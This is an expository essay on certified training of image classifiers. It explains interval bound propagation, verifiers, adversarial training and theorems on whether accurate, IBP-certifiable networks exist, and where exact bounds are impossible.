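# Can gradient-based training find neural networks that are both accurate and certifiably robust?

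## What certified training looks for

Certified training is a family of methods for training neural networks so that a computer program can afterwards prove that their predictions stay the same when the input changes slightly. Most of the research is on image classifiers, which take the pixel values of an image, compute one score per class, called a logit, and predict the class with the largest logit. The layers between input and output each multiply their inputs by weights, add constants and apply a simple nonlinear function. Ordinary training uses gradient descent, which adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce the loss, a measure of error on labelled example images.

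Networks trained in this way can classify nearly every test image correctly and still fail on copies that look unchanged to a person. Researchers call such copies adversarial examples. Adversarial training searches for these examples during training and corrects the network on the ones it finds. The resulting networks withstand most known attacks, but researchers usually can't prove that they withstand every attack. Certified training aims to produce networks for which they can, but so far those networks have been much less accurate. Baader, Mirman and Vechev (2019), in *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks*, described the gap on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. Ordinary networks classified more than 95% of the test images correctly. The best certified network classified 49.49% correctly and was provably stable on 32.04%, and both figures have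 since risen by only a few points. Baader, Mirman and Vechev asked whether certified training could ever succeed or whether some fundamental limit prevented it.

### The property and how to count it

Take an input x₀ with correct label y, and choose a perturbation radius ε. The box around x₀ contains every input x that differs from x₀ by at most ε in each coordinate. For an image this means that every pixel value may move up or down by ε, independently of all the others. Common radii for CIFAR-10 are 2/255 and 8/255 of the pixel range; for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, they are 0.1 and 0.3. Write f_i(x) for the logit of class i. The network is robust at x₀ if

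f_y(x) − f_i(x) > 0 for every x in the box and every wrong class i.

The difference on the left is the margin of the correct class over class i. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, call the property local robustness. It is local because it concerns one network, one input and one radius, and implies nothing about inputs outside the box. The property must still hold at every point in the box, and testing points one at a time cannot establish that. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 coordinates, so its box has 2³⁰⁷² corners.

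*CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2025), a benchmark of certified training methods, measures three percentages over a test set. Natural accuracy is the share of unperturbed inputs that the network classifies correctly. Adversarial accuracy is the share of inputs for which a given attack fails to find a misclassified point in the box. Certified accuracy is the share for which a sound verifier, a program that never proves a false claim, has proved that the network classifies every point in the box correctly.

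The true share of robust inputs lies between certified and adversarial accuracy. Adversarial accuracy can be too high because an attack may miss adversarial examples that exist, while certified accuracy can be too low because a verifier may run out of time or fail to prove that a robust input is robust. Certified accuracy therefore depends on the verifier and its time limit as well as the network, so two papers that use different verifiers may report different values for the same weights.

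### Complete and incomplete verifiers

For each wrong class, a verifier computes a lower bound on the smallest margin anywhere in the box. If all these bounds are positive, the network is robust there. Bounds on the individual logits are enough to show this. *TorchLean* (2026), a formalisation of neural networks in the proof assistant Lean, proves that the prediction is constant on a region when the lower bound on the correct logit exceeds the upper bound on every other logit. With ten classes, checking nine inequalities is therefore enough to prove robustness for the infinitely many images in the box.

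Complete verifiers decide every case if they have enough time. Their method depends on the network's nonlinear function, which in this literature is nearly always the ReLU, R(z) = max(0, z). A ReLU neuron whose input z keeps one sign throughout the box is linear there, and if all neurons were like that, the smallest margin would be easy to compute. The difficulty comes from unstable neurons, whose inputs can be positive or negative within the box. Branch and bound, the usual method, picks an unstable neuron, splits the problem into the cases z ≥ 0 and z ≤ 0, bounds the margin in each, and splits again wherever the bound is inconclusive. With k unstable neurons there can be 2^k cases. The problem is NP-complete, as De Palma (2026) notes in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, so nobody expects a method that is fast on all networks.

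In practice, complete verifiers run under a time limit. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on the field's annual contest, in which each instance consists of a property, a network and a timeout. A tool earns ten points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, earns nothing for a timeout, and loses 150 points for a wrong answer. The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, combines fast linear bounds, computed on a graphics processor, with branch and bound. The organisers also point out a weakness in such proofs. Many verification algorithms reason about exact real numbers, while the deployed network runs in floating-point arithmetic, so rounding can change the outcome of an instance very close to the boundary.

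Incomplete verifiers are faster than complete ones but can't always decide whether a network is robust. They replace each layer with a convex relaxation, a simpler set that contains every output the layer can produce and may contain more, and compute a lower bound on the margin over that set. A positive bound proves robustness, but a negative one is inconclusive because the outputs that make it negative may be ones that only the relaxation allows. Incomplete verifiers are fast enough to run at every training step, unlike complete verifiers.

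(Randomised smoothing, a different technique that classifies many noisy copies of an input and takes a vote, gives a guarantee that holds only with high probability, and it raises a different question from the one pursued here.)

### Interval bound propagation

The cheapest incomplete verifier in common use, and the loosest, is interval bound propagation, or IBP. It carries a lower and an upper bound for each neuron through the network, layer by layer. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, in *Scalable Verified Training for Provably Robust Image Classification*, turned it into a practical training method, and their rules are short. Describe the box that enters a layer by its centre μ and its radius r, each a vector with one entry per neuron. At the input, μ is the image and every entry of r is ε. An affine layer, which computes Wz + b from its input z, produces a box with

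centre μ′ = Wμ + b and radius r′ = |W| r,

where |W| is the weight matrix with every entry replaced by its absolute value. The absolute values are there because a weighted sum is largest when each input with a positive weight sits at the top of its interval and each input with a negative weight at the bottom. Every weight thus widens the interval, whatever its sign. For a ReLU the rule is simpler still. The function never decreases, so an interval from l to u becomes the interval from R(l) to R(u).

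Mao and colleagues work through a toy network, y = 2 − R(x₁ + x₂), where R is the ReLU and both inputs lie between −1 and 1. The sum has centre 0 and radius 2, so it lies in [−2, 2]. The ReLU turns this interval into [0, 2], and subtracting from 2 gives [0, 2] again, which proves that y is never negative. The interval is also exact, since y reaches both 0 and 2.

The bound IBP computes is often not exact. Each rule is tight for a single neuron in a single layer, but IBP keeps only one interval per neuron and drops every relation between neurons. Baader and colleagues give a simple example. For x between 0 and 1, x − x is always 0, but interval arithmetic subtracts [0, 1] from [0, 1] and gets [−1, 1]. In a deep network, the imprecision from each layer carries into the next.

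One source of looseness in interval bounds is easy to avoid. Suppose the correct logit is 3h and a rival logit is 2h, where h is a neuron in the last hidden layer with values between 1 and 2. If the two logits are bounded separately, the correct one can be as low as 3 and the rival as high as 4, so the lower bound on the margin is −1. But the margin is h, which is at least 1. Gowal and colleagues therefore combine the final affine layer and the subtraction of the two logits into one affine step before they apply the interval rule, and they measured a small but consistent benefit.

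IBP is attractive because bounding a whole network takes about as much computation as running it twice. On a small MNIST network, Gowal and colleagues timed one pass through the training data at 1.5 seconds for ordinary training, 3.5 seconds for IBP, 8.5 seconds for adversarial training and 2 minutes for an earlier certified method with tighter bounds.

### Two bounds on the worst case

To train for robustness one needs a loss that reflects the whole box. The usual loss for classifiers is cross-entropy, which Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, write in terms of the margins:

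loss = log(1 + Σ exp(−margin over class i)), summed over the wrong classes i.

The loss is close to zero when all margins are large and grows as any of them shrinks. Adversarial training and certified training both aim to find weights that minimise, on average over the data, the largest loss that any point in the box can cause. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) set out this goal in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. Computing that largest loss exactly is as hard as complete verification, so every method approximates it. Adversarial training uses a lower bound, and certified training uses an upper bound.

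An attack called projected gradient descent (PGD) approximates the maximum loss over the box from below. It starts at a random point in the box, moves every coordinate a fixed step in the direction that increases the loss, clips any coordinate that has left the box back to its edge, and repeats. The training step then reduces the loss at the point where the attack ended. That point is in the box, so its loss cannot exceed the maximum, but how far it falls short is unknown. Mądry and colleagues ran the attack from 100,000 random starting points on each of several images and found that the final losses were tightly clustered, with no outliers. They took this as evidence that gradient-based attacks will rarely find a much higher loss, but conceded that isolated points with a far higher loss might still exist.

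Even small networks can have adversarial examples that PGD misses. Gowal and colleagues show an MNIST image of an 8 for which PGD, with 200 steps and ten restarts at ε = 0.1, found only images that the network still classified as an 8. An exhaustive search of the same perturbation box found an image that the network classifies as a 2.

For the approximation from above, the interval bounds supply a set of worst-case logits. The correct class receives its lower bound and every other class its upper bound. This combination may be one that no actual input produces, but no input in the box produces a worse one. Cross-entropy depends only on the margins and rises whenever one of them falls, so its value on the worst-case logits is at least as large as the true maximum. The result is a sound loss, a proven upper bound on the worst case. In one line:

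loss at the PGD point ≤ largest loss in the box ≤ loss on the worst-case logits.

Suppose a three-class network gives an image the logits 2.5, 1.0 and 0.75, with the correct class first. The ordinary loss is about 0.33. Suppose also that, over the box, IBP gives a lower bound of 2.0 for the correct logit and upper bounds of 1.5 and 2.5 for the other two. Using these bounds as the worst-case logits gives margins of 0.5 and −0.5 and raises the loss to about 1.18. IBP cannot certify the image because one margin is negative. In general, training that pushes the worst-case loss below log 2, or about 0.69, produces a certificate for the image, because the exponentials of the negated margins then sum to less than 1, so every margin must be positive.

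Gowal and colleagues minimise a weighted sum of the ordinary loss and this one. They start with ε at zero and all the weight on the ordinary loss, then gradually increase ε and move weight to the other loss.

Adversarial training can produce a network that resists attacks but is very hard to certify. In the benchmark of Mao and colleagues, a network trained on PGD points reached 99.47% natural and 98.97% adversarial accuracy on MNIST at ε = 0.1. Its certified accuracy was about zero. With a modern complete verifier and 1,000 seconds per image, they could not certify any of the first ten images, and they stopped there. A network with the same architecture trained with IBP had a certified accuracy of 98.26%. The adversarially trained network may well be robust on most of these digits, but nobody can prove it in a reasonable time.

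The sound loss can be high because some input in the box fools the network, or because the bounds are loose even though no input does. Gradient descent on this loss addresses both problems at once, and can reduce accuracy merely to tighten the bounds. Several recent methods therefore train on a mixture of the two approximations, which is no longer a proven bound. Their certificates are still valid because a sound verifier issues them after training, and its proofs don't depend on how the weights were found.

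### One function, two sets of weights

Whether a network is robust depends only on the function it computes. Whether IBP can prove it depends on the weights as well. Two small networks with one input x make the difference plain:

A(x) = R(1 − R(x))

B(x) = R(1 − 1.5 R(x) + 0.5 R(x))

In B, the two inner terms are separate neurons that compute the same thing. Since −1.5 + 0.5 = −1, the networks agree at every x. Both return 1 for negative x, decrease linearly to 0 at x = 1, and remain at 0 for larger x. On the box [0, 1], the true range of outputs is [0, 1].

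| Step, for x in [0, 1] | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Inner neurons | one, in [0, 1] | two, each in [0, 1] |
| Centre before the outer ReLU | 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 | 1 − 0.75 + 0.25 = 0.5 |
| Radius before the outer ReLU | 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 | (1.5 + 0.5) × 0.5 = 1 |
| Interval before the outer ReLU | [0, 1] | [−0.5, 1.5] |
| Output interval | [0, 1] | [0, 1.5] |

The intervals have the same centre because the signed weights have the same sum, but their radii differ because the sums of the absolute weights differ. Baader and colleagues give a pair of networks that compute the same function and have these same two output intervals, and they ask for a proof that the output stays between −0.25 and 1.25. IBP can prove this for only one of the networks, while a complete verifier would prove it for both.

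The upper bound from IBP can be arbitrarily loose. Replacing the weights −1.5 and 0.5 with −(1 + a) and a, for any positive a, leaves the function unchanged but makes the bound 1 + a. The same function therefore has some weight settings for which IBP gives exact bounds and others for which its bounds are too loose to be useful.

A and B have equal natural accuracy and equal adversarial accuracy on any data, and the ordinary loss and the loss at a given PGD point are the same for both, but a loss computed from the interval bounds is lower for A. So certified training has to find, among the many weight settings that compute an acceptable function, one whose robustness the verifier can prove.

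Gowal and colleagues observed the bounds from interval bound propagation (IBP) tighten as they trained networks with it. They trained a small network on thirteen points in the plane and, for one point, plotted the outputs that the box around it can actually produce alongside the box that IBP computes. The computed box was far too large at the start but fitted closely after 800 steps. On full-sized problems, they compared IBP's certificates with those of a nearly exact verifier run on the same trained networks. For CIFAR-10 at a radius of 8/255, IBP certified 31.56% of the test images and the stronger verifier certified 32.04%. The gap was wider at 2/255, where the figures were 44.12% and 50.02%. IBP's bounds are nearly useless on ordinary networks, but they were usable at both radii because training had adjusted the weights to suit them. These networks also lost some natural accuracy in the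 process.

### Why a trained network may certify badly

When certified training produces few certificates, or many certificates but poor natural accuracy, there are four possible causes, and they need different remedies.

There may be no weights that make a network both accurate and certifiably robust. This is certain if two inputs with different labels lie within 2ε of each other in every coordinate, because their boxes then share a point and no classifier can give it both labels. Accurate and robust functions may also exist without any network computing one in a form IBP can certify. Baader and colleagues proved that this second problem does not arise for continuous functions if the network can be as large as necessary. The next section discusses their theorem.

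The network may be too small: the one that the theorem proves to exist may need more neurons than the chosen architecture has. Mądry and colleagues found that even adversarial training, which doesn't involve proving robustness, needs considerably larger networks than ordinary training does.

Good weights may exist for this architecture, but gradient descent did not find them with the starting point, loss and schedule used. Baader and colleagues inferred from their theorem that if a satisfactory network exists and training does not find its certifiable counterpart, then either the network lacked capacity or the optimiser failed.

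Finally, the trained network may not generalise, meaning that it can be certified on its training images but fails on new ones. The theorem doesn't address this, because it assumes a satisfactory function is given, whereas training has to infer one from examples. Two studies suggest that the problem occurs in practice. Mao and colleagues found that networks trained with previously published settings often overfitted, and countered this with stronger regularisation, a penalty on large weights. When Kaulen and colleagues chose training settings using a held-out fifth of the CIFAR-10 training images, their test results were consistently worse than when they tuned on the test set itself, as much of the field does.

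Poor generalisation is the easiest of the four to detect, because certified accuracy is higher on the training images than on the test images. The other three produce poor results on the training images too. Making the network larger tests whether it was too small, but the test is imperfect because a larger network may also be easier to optimise. Showing that the search failed requires better weights for the same architecture, either found by a different method or constructed directly. A low score does not show this, even over many runs of the same method, because the score would also be low if no better weights existed.

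## Whether accurate, certifiable weights exist

Before Baader and colleagues proved their theorem, it was unknown whether any weights could make a network both accurate and certifiable by IBP. Mathematicians had known since 1989 that a neural network can approximate any continuous function as closely as desired, but that result concerns the output at single points. It is enough for someone with a complete verifier and unlimited time. IBP also needs useful interval bounds, and networks A and B showed that a network can compute the right function without having them.

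The 2019 theorem covers the bounds as well. Let f be a continuous function on a closed and bounded set of inputs, and choose a tolerance δ > 0. Then there is a ReLU network n such that, for every box B in the set,

[l + δ, u − δ] ⊆ IBP bounds of n on B ⊆ [l − δ, u + δ],

where l and u are the smallest and largest values of f on B. The right-hand inclusion means that IBP overshoots the true range of f by at most δ at either end. The left-hand one allows the computed interval to fall short by up to δ, since n only approximates f. When B is a single point, the statement reduces to the classical theorem. The same network serves for all boxes, large and small. Tighter relaxations never give wider bounds than IBP, so the result holds for them too.

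Accurate bounds on each logit can still fail to prove which one is larger, as the earlier example with the logits 3h and 2h showed. To certify a classifier, one can instead approximate each logit's lead over its best rival, g_i = f_i − max f_j over all j ≠ i. Replacing the logits with these leads leaves every prediction unchanged. If the classifier is robust on a box with smallest margin m, then g_y is at least m there and every other g_i is at most −m. A network that approximates the leads to a tolerance δ below m therefore has a positive lower bound on the correct logit and negative upper bounds on the others. On a finite test set, one can choose δ below the smallest positive m, and IBP then certifies every image that a complete verifier could have certified on the original classifier.

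### How the construction works

Baader and colleagues prove the theorem by constructing the network. They cut f into horizontal slices of height δ/2, starting from its minimum ξ₀. Slice k contributes the part of f(x) between the heights ξ_k and ξ_{k+1}, so adding all the slices to ξ₀ gives f(x). For each slice, the network has a subnetwork n_k that outputs 1 where f is clearly above the slice, 0 where f is clearly below it, and a value between 0 and 1 near the slice. The whole network computes ξ₀ + (δ/2) Σ n_k(x).

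The switches consist of local bumps on a grid. The grid is fine enough that f changes by at most δ/2 between two points that differ by at most one grid step in each coordinate. Each box on which f stays at least δ/2 above the top of slice k has a smallest grid-aligned box around it, and the subnetwork n_k gets one bump for each distinct grid box obtained this way. A bump equals 1 on its grid box and drops to 0 before the next grid points. With m inputs, it is the minimum of 2m ramps, one per face of the grid box, cut off at 0 and 1. IBP isn't exact on a minimum, so the ramps are steep enough to absorb the error. For each bump, IBP then computes exactly 1 when the input box lies inside the grid box, exactly 0 when it lies outside the surrounding ring of grid points, and always gives bounds within [0, 1].

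Bumps overlap, so their sum can exceed 1. Each n_k therefore ends with a clip, min(1, z) = 1 − R(1 − z), which limits the imprecision. Without the clip, a large input box could touch thousands of bumps, and each would add its uncertainty to the total.

Consider what IBP computes on a box B where f ranges from l to u:

- For a slice whose top is at least δ/2 below l, some bump contains all of B and contributes exactly 1. The other bumps contribute at least 0, and the clip brings the total back to exactly 1.
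- For a slice whose bottom is at least δ/2 above u, every bump contributes exactly 0.
- For a slice well inside the range from l to u, IBP computes [0, 1]. This is correct, since f passes both above and below the slice somewhere in B.

Only two slices near l and two near u remain. The clip limits the error from each slice to its height, δ/2, so the bounds are off by at most δ at each end, however many slices and bumps the network has.

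Baader, Mirman and Vechev illustrate this with f(x) = −x³ + 3x on [−2, 2], cutting its range into five slices of height 0.8, so that δ is 1.6. On the box [−1, 1] the true range is [−2, 2], and IBP computes [−2, 1.2]. The upper end is too low because the top slice has no bumps, which it would have only if f reached 2.8 somewhere. The network's largest possible output is therefore −2 + 4 × 0.8 = 1.2, which is within δ of the true maximum, 2.

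### How large the network has to be

Wang, Albarghouthi and colleagues (2020) point out in *Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks* that the construction grows exponentially with the input dimension. For a rough count, suppose every input coordinate runs from 0 to 1, f changes by no more than the largest change in any coordinate, and δ is 0.1. The grid then needs 20 steps per coordinate. Along one coordinate there are 21 × 22 / 2 = 231 ways to choose the two ends of a grid box, counting those of zero width, so with m inputs there are 231^m possible grid boxes. That is 53,361 for two inputs, about 4 × 10²³ for ten, and about 10⁷²⁶¹ for the 3,072 inputs of a CIFAR-10 image. Many of these boxes are redundant because they lie inside larger ones that qualify for the same slice, but the smallest grid cells alone number 20^m. The size of a single bump hardly matters by comparison,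 because it grows only linearly with m. Wang and colleagues count 10m − 3 ReLUs per bump in the 2019 construction and 4m + 2 in their own.

These figures are for one construction, so a smaller network might also work. Baader and colleagues left the necessary size as an open question.

Most of the cost comes from asking for tight bounds on every box in the input space. Certifying a given set of images takes far less. Suppose that any two images with different labels differ by more than 2ε + w in some coordinate, for some w > 0. A simpler bump will then do. For a training image a, define

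bump(x) = R(1 − (1/w) Σ [R(x_k − a_k − ε) + R(a_k − ε − x_k)]), summed over the coordinates k.

The inner terms measure how far x lies outside the box around a. IBP computes them as exactly 0 on that box, so the bump is 1 there. On the box around an image with another label, some coordinate is at least w outside, so IBP computes the bump as 0. If each class's logit is the sum of the bumps of its images, then on the box around any training image, IBP proves that the correct logit is at least 1 and all the others are 0. This takes 2 × 3,072 + 1 = 6,145 ReLUs per image, or about 307 million for the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10.

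CIFAR-10 easily meets the condition on distances. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020), Yang and colleagues found that the smallest distance between two training images of different classes is about 0.21 of the pixel range, while 2ε is about 0.063 at the larger common radius, 8/255. So a huge, but not astronomically huge, network has weights that give 100% natural accuracy and 100% certified accuracy on the training set. That network is useless on new images, because it gives every class a score of zero on any image that isn't close to one it has stored. Requiring only that such weights exist for the training images is therefore a weak requirement. The interesting question is whether networks of ordinary size can be certifiable and also work on new images.

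### What the theorem implies about a failed search

Baader and colleagues concluded from the theorem that if training fails to find the certifiable counterpart of a satisfactory network, "either n did not possess the required capacity or the optimizer was unsuccessful". This inference is valid but supports less than it may seem to.

One weakness is that the lowest known upper limit on "the required capacity" is exponential, so any network that fits on a computer may lack it. A disappointing result from certified training is therefore always compatible with the first alternative, and by itself is no evidence against the optimiser. The two alternatives also leave out the choice of loss. A sound loss rewards tight bounds as well as correct predictions, so in a network of limited size, gradient descent may reach the lowest possible loss and still end at weights with poor natural accuracy. It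 would be odd to call that a failure of the optimiser.

A more basic limitation is that the theorem assumes a satisfactory network already exists. It preserves the original function's robustness but adds none. When Baader, Mirman and Vechev wrote their paper, the best networks withstood known attacks on somewhat more than 50% of the CIFAR-10 test images. Applying the theorem to such a network could at most have raised certified accuracy from 32% to that level. No known network was robust enough to close the rest of the gap to ordinary accuracy, and the proof does not guarantee that such a function can be learned.

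The data might even rule out such a function. If identical inputs sometimes carry different labels, even the best possible classifier makes mistakes, and statisticians call its error rate the Bayes error. Requiring robustness can only raise this minimum, because a classifier cannot be robustly correct on two inputs with different labels if their boxes overlap. In 2024, Ruihan Zhang and Jun Sun used this argument to derive an upper limit on certified accuracy in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*. They computed a limit of 67.49% for CIFAR-10, when the best certified network had reached 62.84% at a radius of 2/255. If they are right, certified accuracy there can rise only a little further.

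There are good reasons to doubt the 67% ceiling. Such a limit depends on how the classes are distributed over all possible images, and Zhang and Sun had to estimate that distribution because a finite collection of images doesn't determine it. Yang and colleagues found that boxes around training images of different classes remain far apart even at 8/255, four times the radius in question. This doesn't prove that the underlying classes are separate, since a larger sample could contain closer pairs. But a person labeling CIFAR-10 images would almost certainly give the same labels to copies altered by 2/255, because they look identical, and this is hard to reconcile with so low a ceiling. For now, the Bayes-error bound is better read as an estimate under particular assumptions than as a proven limit on this data set.

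### Other activation functions and real computers

The construction of 2019 uses the ReLU in every part, and one might suspect that the theorem depends on some peculiarity of that function. Wang and colleagues showed that it doesn't. Their version holds for any activation function they call squashable. This means that the function, or some combination of copies of it, never decreases and levels off at two different finite values on the left and on the right. The sigmoid and the hyperbolic tangent do so directly. The ReLU grows without limit, but R(1 − R(−x)) levels off at 0 and 1, and so the ReLU qualifies. (This combination is network A from the earlier example with its input reversed.)

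Multiplying the input of such a function by a large number squeezes its rise into a narrow interval, which makes it nearly a step. The difference of two shifted steps is close to 1 on an interval and close to 0 away from it, and combining one such difference per coordinate gives a bump. A sigmoid approaches its limits without reaching them, so each step has a small error. Wang and colleagues allow for this error by cutting the target function into slices of height δ/3 instead of δ/2. They conclude that any classification task with a robust solution has an IBP-certifiable network with almost any activation function in use. However, they prove that constructing such a network is computationally hard in general.

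Both proofs assume exact arithmetic on real numbers, but floating-point arithmetic has finitely many numbers, rounds after each operation and overflows when values grow too large. The constructions need some very large weights, so rounding them to the nearest available number breaks the proofs. *Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) proves a stronger version for floating-point networks. For any function on inputs between −1 and 1, continuous or not, with its values rounded to floating-point numbers, there is a floating-point network for which interval analysis gives exactly the smallest and largest rounded values on every box.

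The theorem of Hwang and colleagues covers nearly all activation functions used in practice, and even the identity function. Over the real numbers, a network with the identity as its activation can compute only affine functions. In floating-point arithmetic, every multiplication and addition is followed by rounding, which is not linear, so the network can compute other functions too. As a corollary, for any robust floating-point classifier there is a network that makes the same predictions and that interval analysis can prove robust. The analysis itself runs in floating-point arithmetic, so these proofs apply to the software as it runs. However, a network whose behaviour depends on rounding errors would be undesirable in practice, and this theorem, like the earlier ones, does not provide a training method.

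### Where exact bounds are impossible

Over the real numbers, the tolerance δ can be arbitrarily small, but in general it can't be zero. *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (Mirman, Baader and Vechev, 2021) shows this with three points on a line, where −2 and 2 have a negative label and 0 has a positive one. Half the distance between neighbouring points is 1, so a classifier can be robust at every radius below 1, and many networks are. But there is no ReLU network, of any size or shape, for which IBP can prove this robustness for all three points at all of these radii.

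The proof uses a lemma by Mirman and colleagues. If a network maps two different inputs to the same output, then there is a box strictly between those inputs on which IBP's bounds include that output. A continuous function that is positive everywhere between −1 and 1 and negative just outside must be zero at both −1 and 1. There is therefore a box strictly inside (−1, 1) on which IBP cannot exclude 0, so it cannot prove that the output is positive. IBP also fails on any larger box containing this one, including one centred at 0 with a radius below 1.

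This is compatible with the 2019 theorem, although the two seem to conflict, and a small example shows how. The function 1 − |x| classifies the three points correctly and is robust at every radius below 1. The obvious network for |x| is R(x) + R(−x). On the box [−r, r], the true maximum of |x| is r, but IBP bounds each term by r and the sum by 2r, so it can prove that 1 − |x| is positive only when r is below 0.5.

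Now cut |x| into slices of height h, as in the construction above. Let s_k(x) be a ramp that rises from 0 at x = kh to 1 at x = (k + 1)h and then stays at 1. Slice k of |x| is

h × min(1, s_k(x) + s_k(−x)).

An actual input x cannot be both positive and negative, so at least one of the two ramps is 0 and the clip does nothing. The network therefore computes |x| exactly. The clip affects only IBP, which treats the two ramps as unrelated and would otherwise count each slice twice. On [−r, r], IBP now computes the correct interval for every slice wholly below r. Only the slice containing r is loose. Both ramps reach the same fraction t there, and IBP computes min(1, 2t) where the true value is t, an error of at most half a slice.

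| Network for \|x\| on [−3, 3] | ReLUs | IBP certifies the point 0 at every radius below |
|---|---|---|
| R(x) + R(−x) | 2 | 0.5 |
| slices of height 0.5 | 30 | 0.75 |
| slices of height 0.1 | 150 | 0.95 |
| slices of height 0.01 | 1,500 | 0.995 |

The two outer points are no problem, since one ramp in each pair is 0 throughout their boxes and the bounds there are exact. For any fixed radius below 1, some row far enough down the table certifies all three points. But no single row reaches 1, and by the theorem of Mirman, Baader and Vechev no cleverer network would. (Their argument relies on continuity, so it does not contradict the exact result for floating-point networks.)

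Mirman and colleagues overstate their theorem when they present it as an explanation of the gap between certified and ordinary accuracy. The impossibility they prove appears only at radii arbitrarily close to half the distance between differently labelled points, where the boxes almost touch. On CIFAR-10, the boxes around the training images are far from touching at the usual radii, and one network with a positive tolerance is enough.

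They also prove a result that holds even when there is a wide gap between the boxes, but only for networks with one hidden layer. Place points at 2, 4, 6 and so on, with alternating labels, and require the network to output exactly 1 or −1 at each point. For a radius α of at most 1, IBP cannot certify any such network on a set of 2/α + 5 or more points, with 2/α rounded up. At a radius of 0.5, this rules out certifying nine or more points. Once a ReLU in a single layer switches on, it stays on for all inputs further in the same direction. To make the function rise and fall repeatedly, later neurons therefore have to cancel the slopes of earlier ones, but IBP adds the absolute values of these slopes instead of letting them cancel. A network with one hidden layer can classify these points robustly, but it cannot clip the sum afterward, as the deeper constructions do to keep the errors from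 accumulating.

### Whether tighter relaxations escape the limit

IBP cannot give exact bounds for a function as simple as |x|, but a tighter relaxation might. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (Baader, Müller and colleagues, 2023) compares the relaxations in common use, which differ in how they treat an unstable ReLU with input z between l < 0 and u > 0. IBP keeps only the range of the output, from 0 to u. The triangle relaxation uses the smallest convex region around the graph of the ReLU, a triangle bounded below by the lines 0 and z and above by the line u(z − l)/(u − l). DeepPoly, which is mathematically equivalent to CROWN, keeps the upper line but only one of the lower ones, so it needs less computation. All of these handle one neuron at a time, whereas multi-neuron relaxations enclose the joint behaviour of several neurons in a layer.

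In this 2023 paper, a relaxation can express a function precisely if some finite ReLU network computes the function exactly and the relaxation's bounds on that network equal the function's true range on every input box. The functions are continuous and piecewise linear, like every function a ReLU network computes. The results for functions of one input follow.

| Functions of one input | IBP | DeepPoly and triangle | Multi-neuron |
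|---|---|---|---|
| monotone | all | all | all |
| convex | not all | all | all |
| any piecewise linear | not all | open | all |

Tighter relaxations can express more functions and can also allow more networks to express the same function. For example, a convex function with ten kinks can be built from a linear term and ten ReLUs, each of which may open to the left or to the right. The triangle relaxation gives exact bounds for all 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, while DeepPoly does so for only one. Baader and colleagues suggest that training with tighter relaxations could therefore reach better networks, if researchers can overcome the optimisation problems it causes.

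With two inputs, by contrast, relaxations that treat neurons one at a time fail even on max(x, y), which is convex, monotone and easy to bound by hand because its range on a box follows from two corners. A network with one ReLU computes it as y + R(x − y). On the unit square the true range is [0, 1], but IBP gives [0, 2] because it bounds y and R(x − y) separately. The triangle relaxation replaces R(x − y) with at most (x − y + 1)/2, so the upper bound is (x + y + 1)/2, which reaches 1.5 at x = y = 1. The 2023 paper proves that no other finite network does better on every box. Near some point on the diagonal x = y, the input to each ReLU either keeps its sign or changes sign exactly on the diagonal. On a small enough box there, the whole network can be reduced to y + R(x − y) without loosening the triangle bounds, and the reduced network has the same proportional error as before. The proof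 covers every relaxation that treats neurons one at a time, because none is tighter than the triangle.

Baader and colleagues conclude that single-neuron relaxations fundamentally limit what networks can express. This is true in their sense of the term, but the limit is narrower than it sounds. The network

1 − R(1 − y − R(x − y))

also equals max(x, y) on the unit square, and on that square even IBP gives exactly [0, 1]. The added clip removes the excess. On the smaller box where x and y run from 0 to 0.5, IBP again gives [0, 1] although the true range is [0, 0.5]. So exact bounds on one chosen box are easy, and what no network can provide is exact bounds on all boxes at once. A robustness certificate doesn't require that. It concerns one box for each image, and it needs a positive margin there, not the exact range. The failure on max therefore sets no ceiling on certified accuracy. It may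 still matter for networks of realistic size, which cannot spend neurons on clipping every function at every scale.

### Relaxing several neurons together

Multi-neuron relaxations handle max without rewriting it. For y + R(x − y) on the unit square, the joint constraints include R(x − y) ≤ 1 − y, which a relaxation of the ReLU alone can't include. Adding y to both sides gives the exact upper bound of 1. In *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024) asked whether using the tightest convex relaxation of every layer would always give exact bounds.

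It would not, and their counterexample needs only two inputs. Its first layer, followed by ReLUs, maps the square [−1, 1]² to points (u₁, u₂) that form a triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1) and two spikes along the axes that end at (2, 0) and (0, 2). The rest of the network computes |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1|, which is at least 1 everywhere on this set. But a convex relaxation that works layer by layer has to include every point between the tips of the spikes. The point halfway between them is (1, 1), which no input produces and where the later layers output 0, so the relaxation's lower bound is at most 0. Scaling up the output weights makes this error arbitrarily large.

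The problem remains even when a relaxation analyses several layers together. Mao and colleagues separate the two halves of such a network with layers that pass their input on unchanged, adding enough of them that the relaxation cannot cover both halves at once. This defeats any relaxation that spans a fixed fraction of the layers, even 99% of them. They call the result a universal convex barrier because it applies to every convex relaxation except one that treats the entire network as a single block.

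Mao, Zhang and Vechev offer two ways around this problem. The first is to rewrite the network. For any ReLU network and any chosen input region, there is an equivalent network on which the best layer-by-layer relaxation is exact. The proof appends a clip at the output's true minimum and maximum, so building the network requires already knowing the exact bounds, which they acknowledge is impractical. The clip for max shows that IBP can also be exact on a fixed box, and their theorem likewise fixes the input region in advance. This weakens their claim, based on the failure on max, that single-neuron relaxations cannot achieve the same result. Max itself gives a fairer comparison, because the multi-neuron relaxation gives exact bounds on every box without changing the network.

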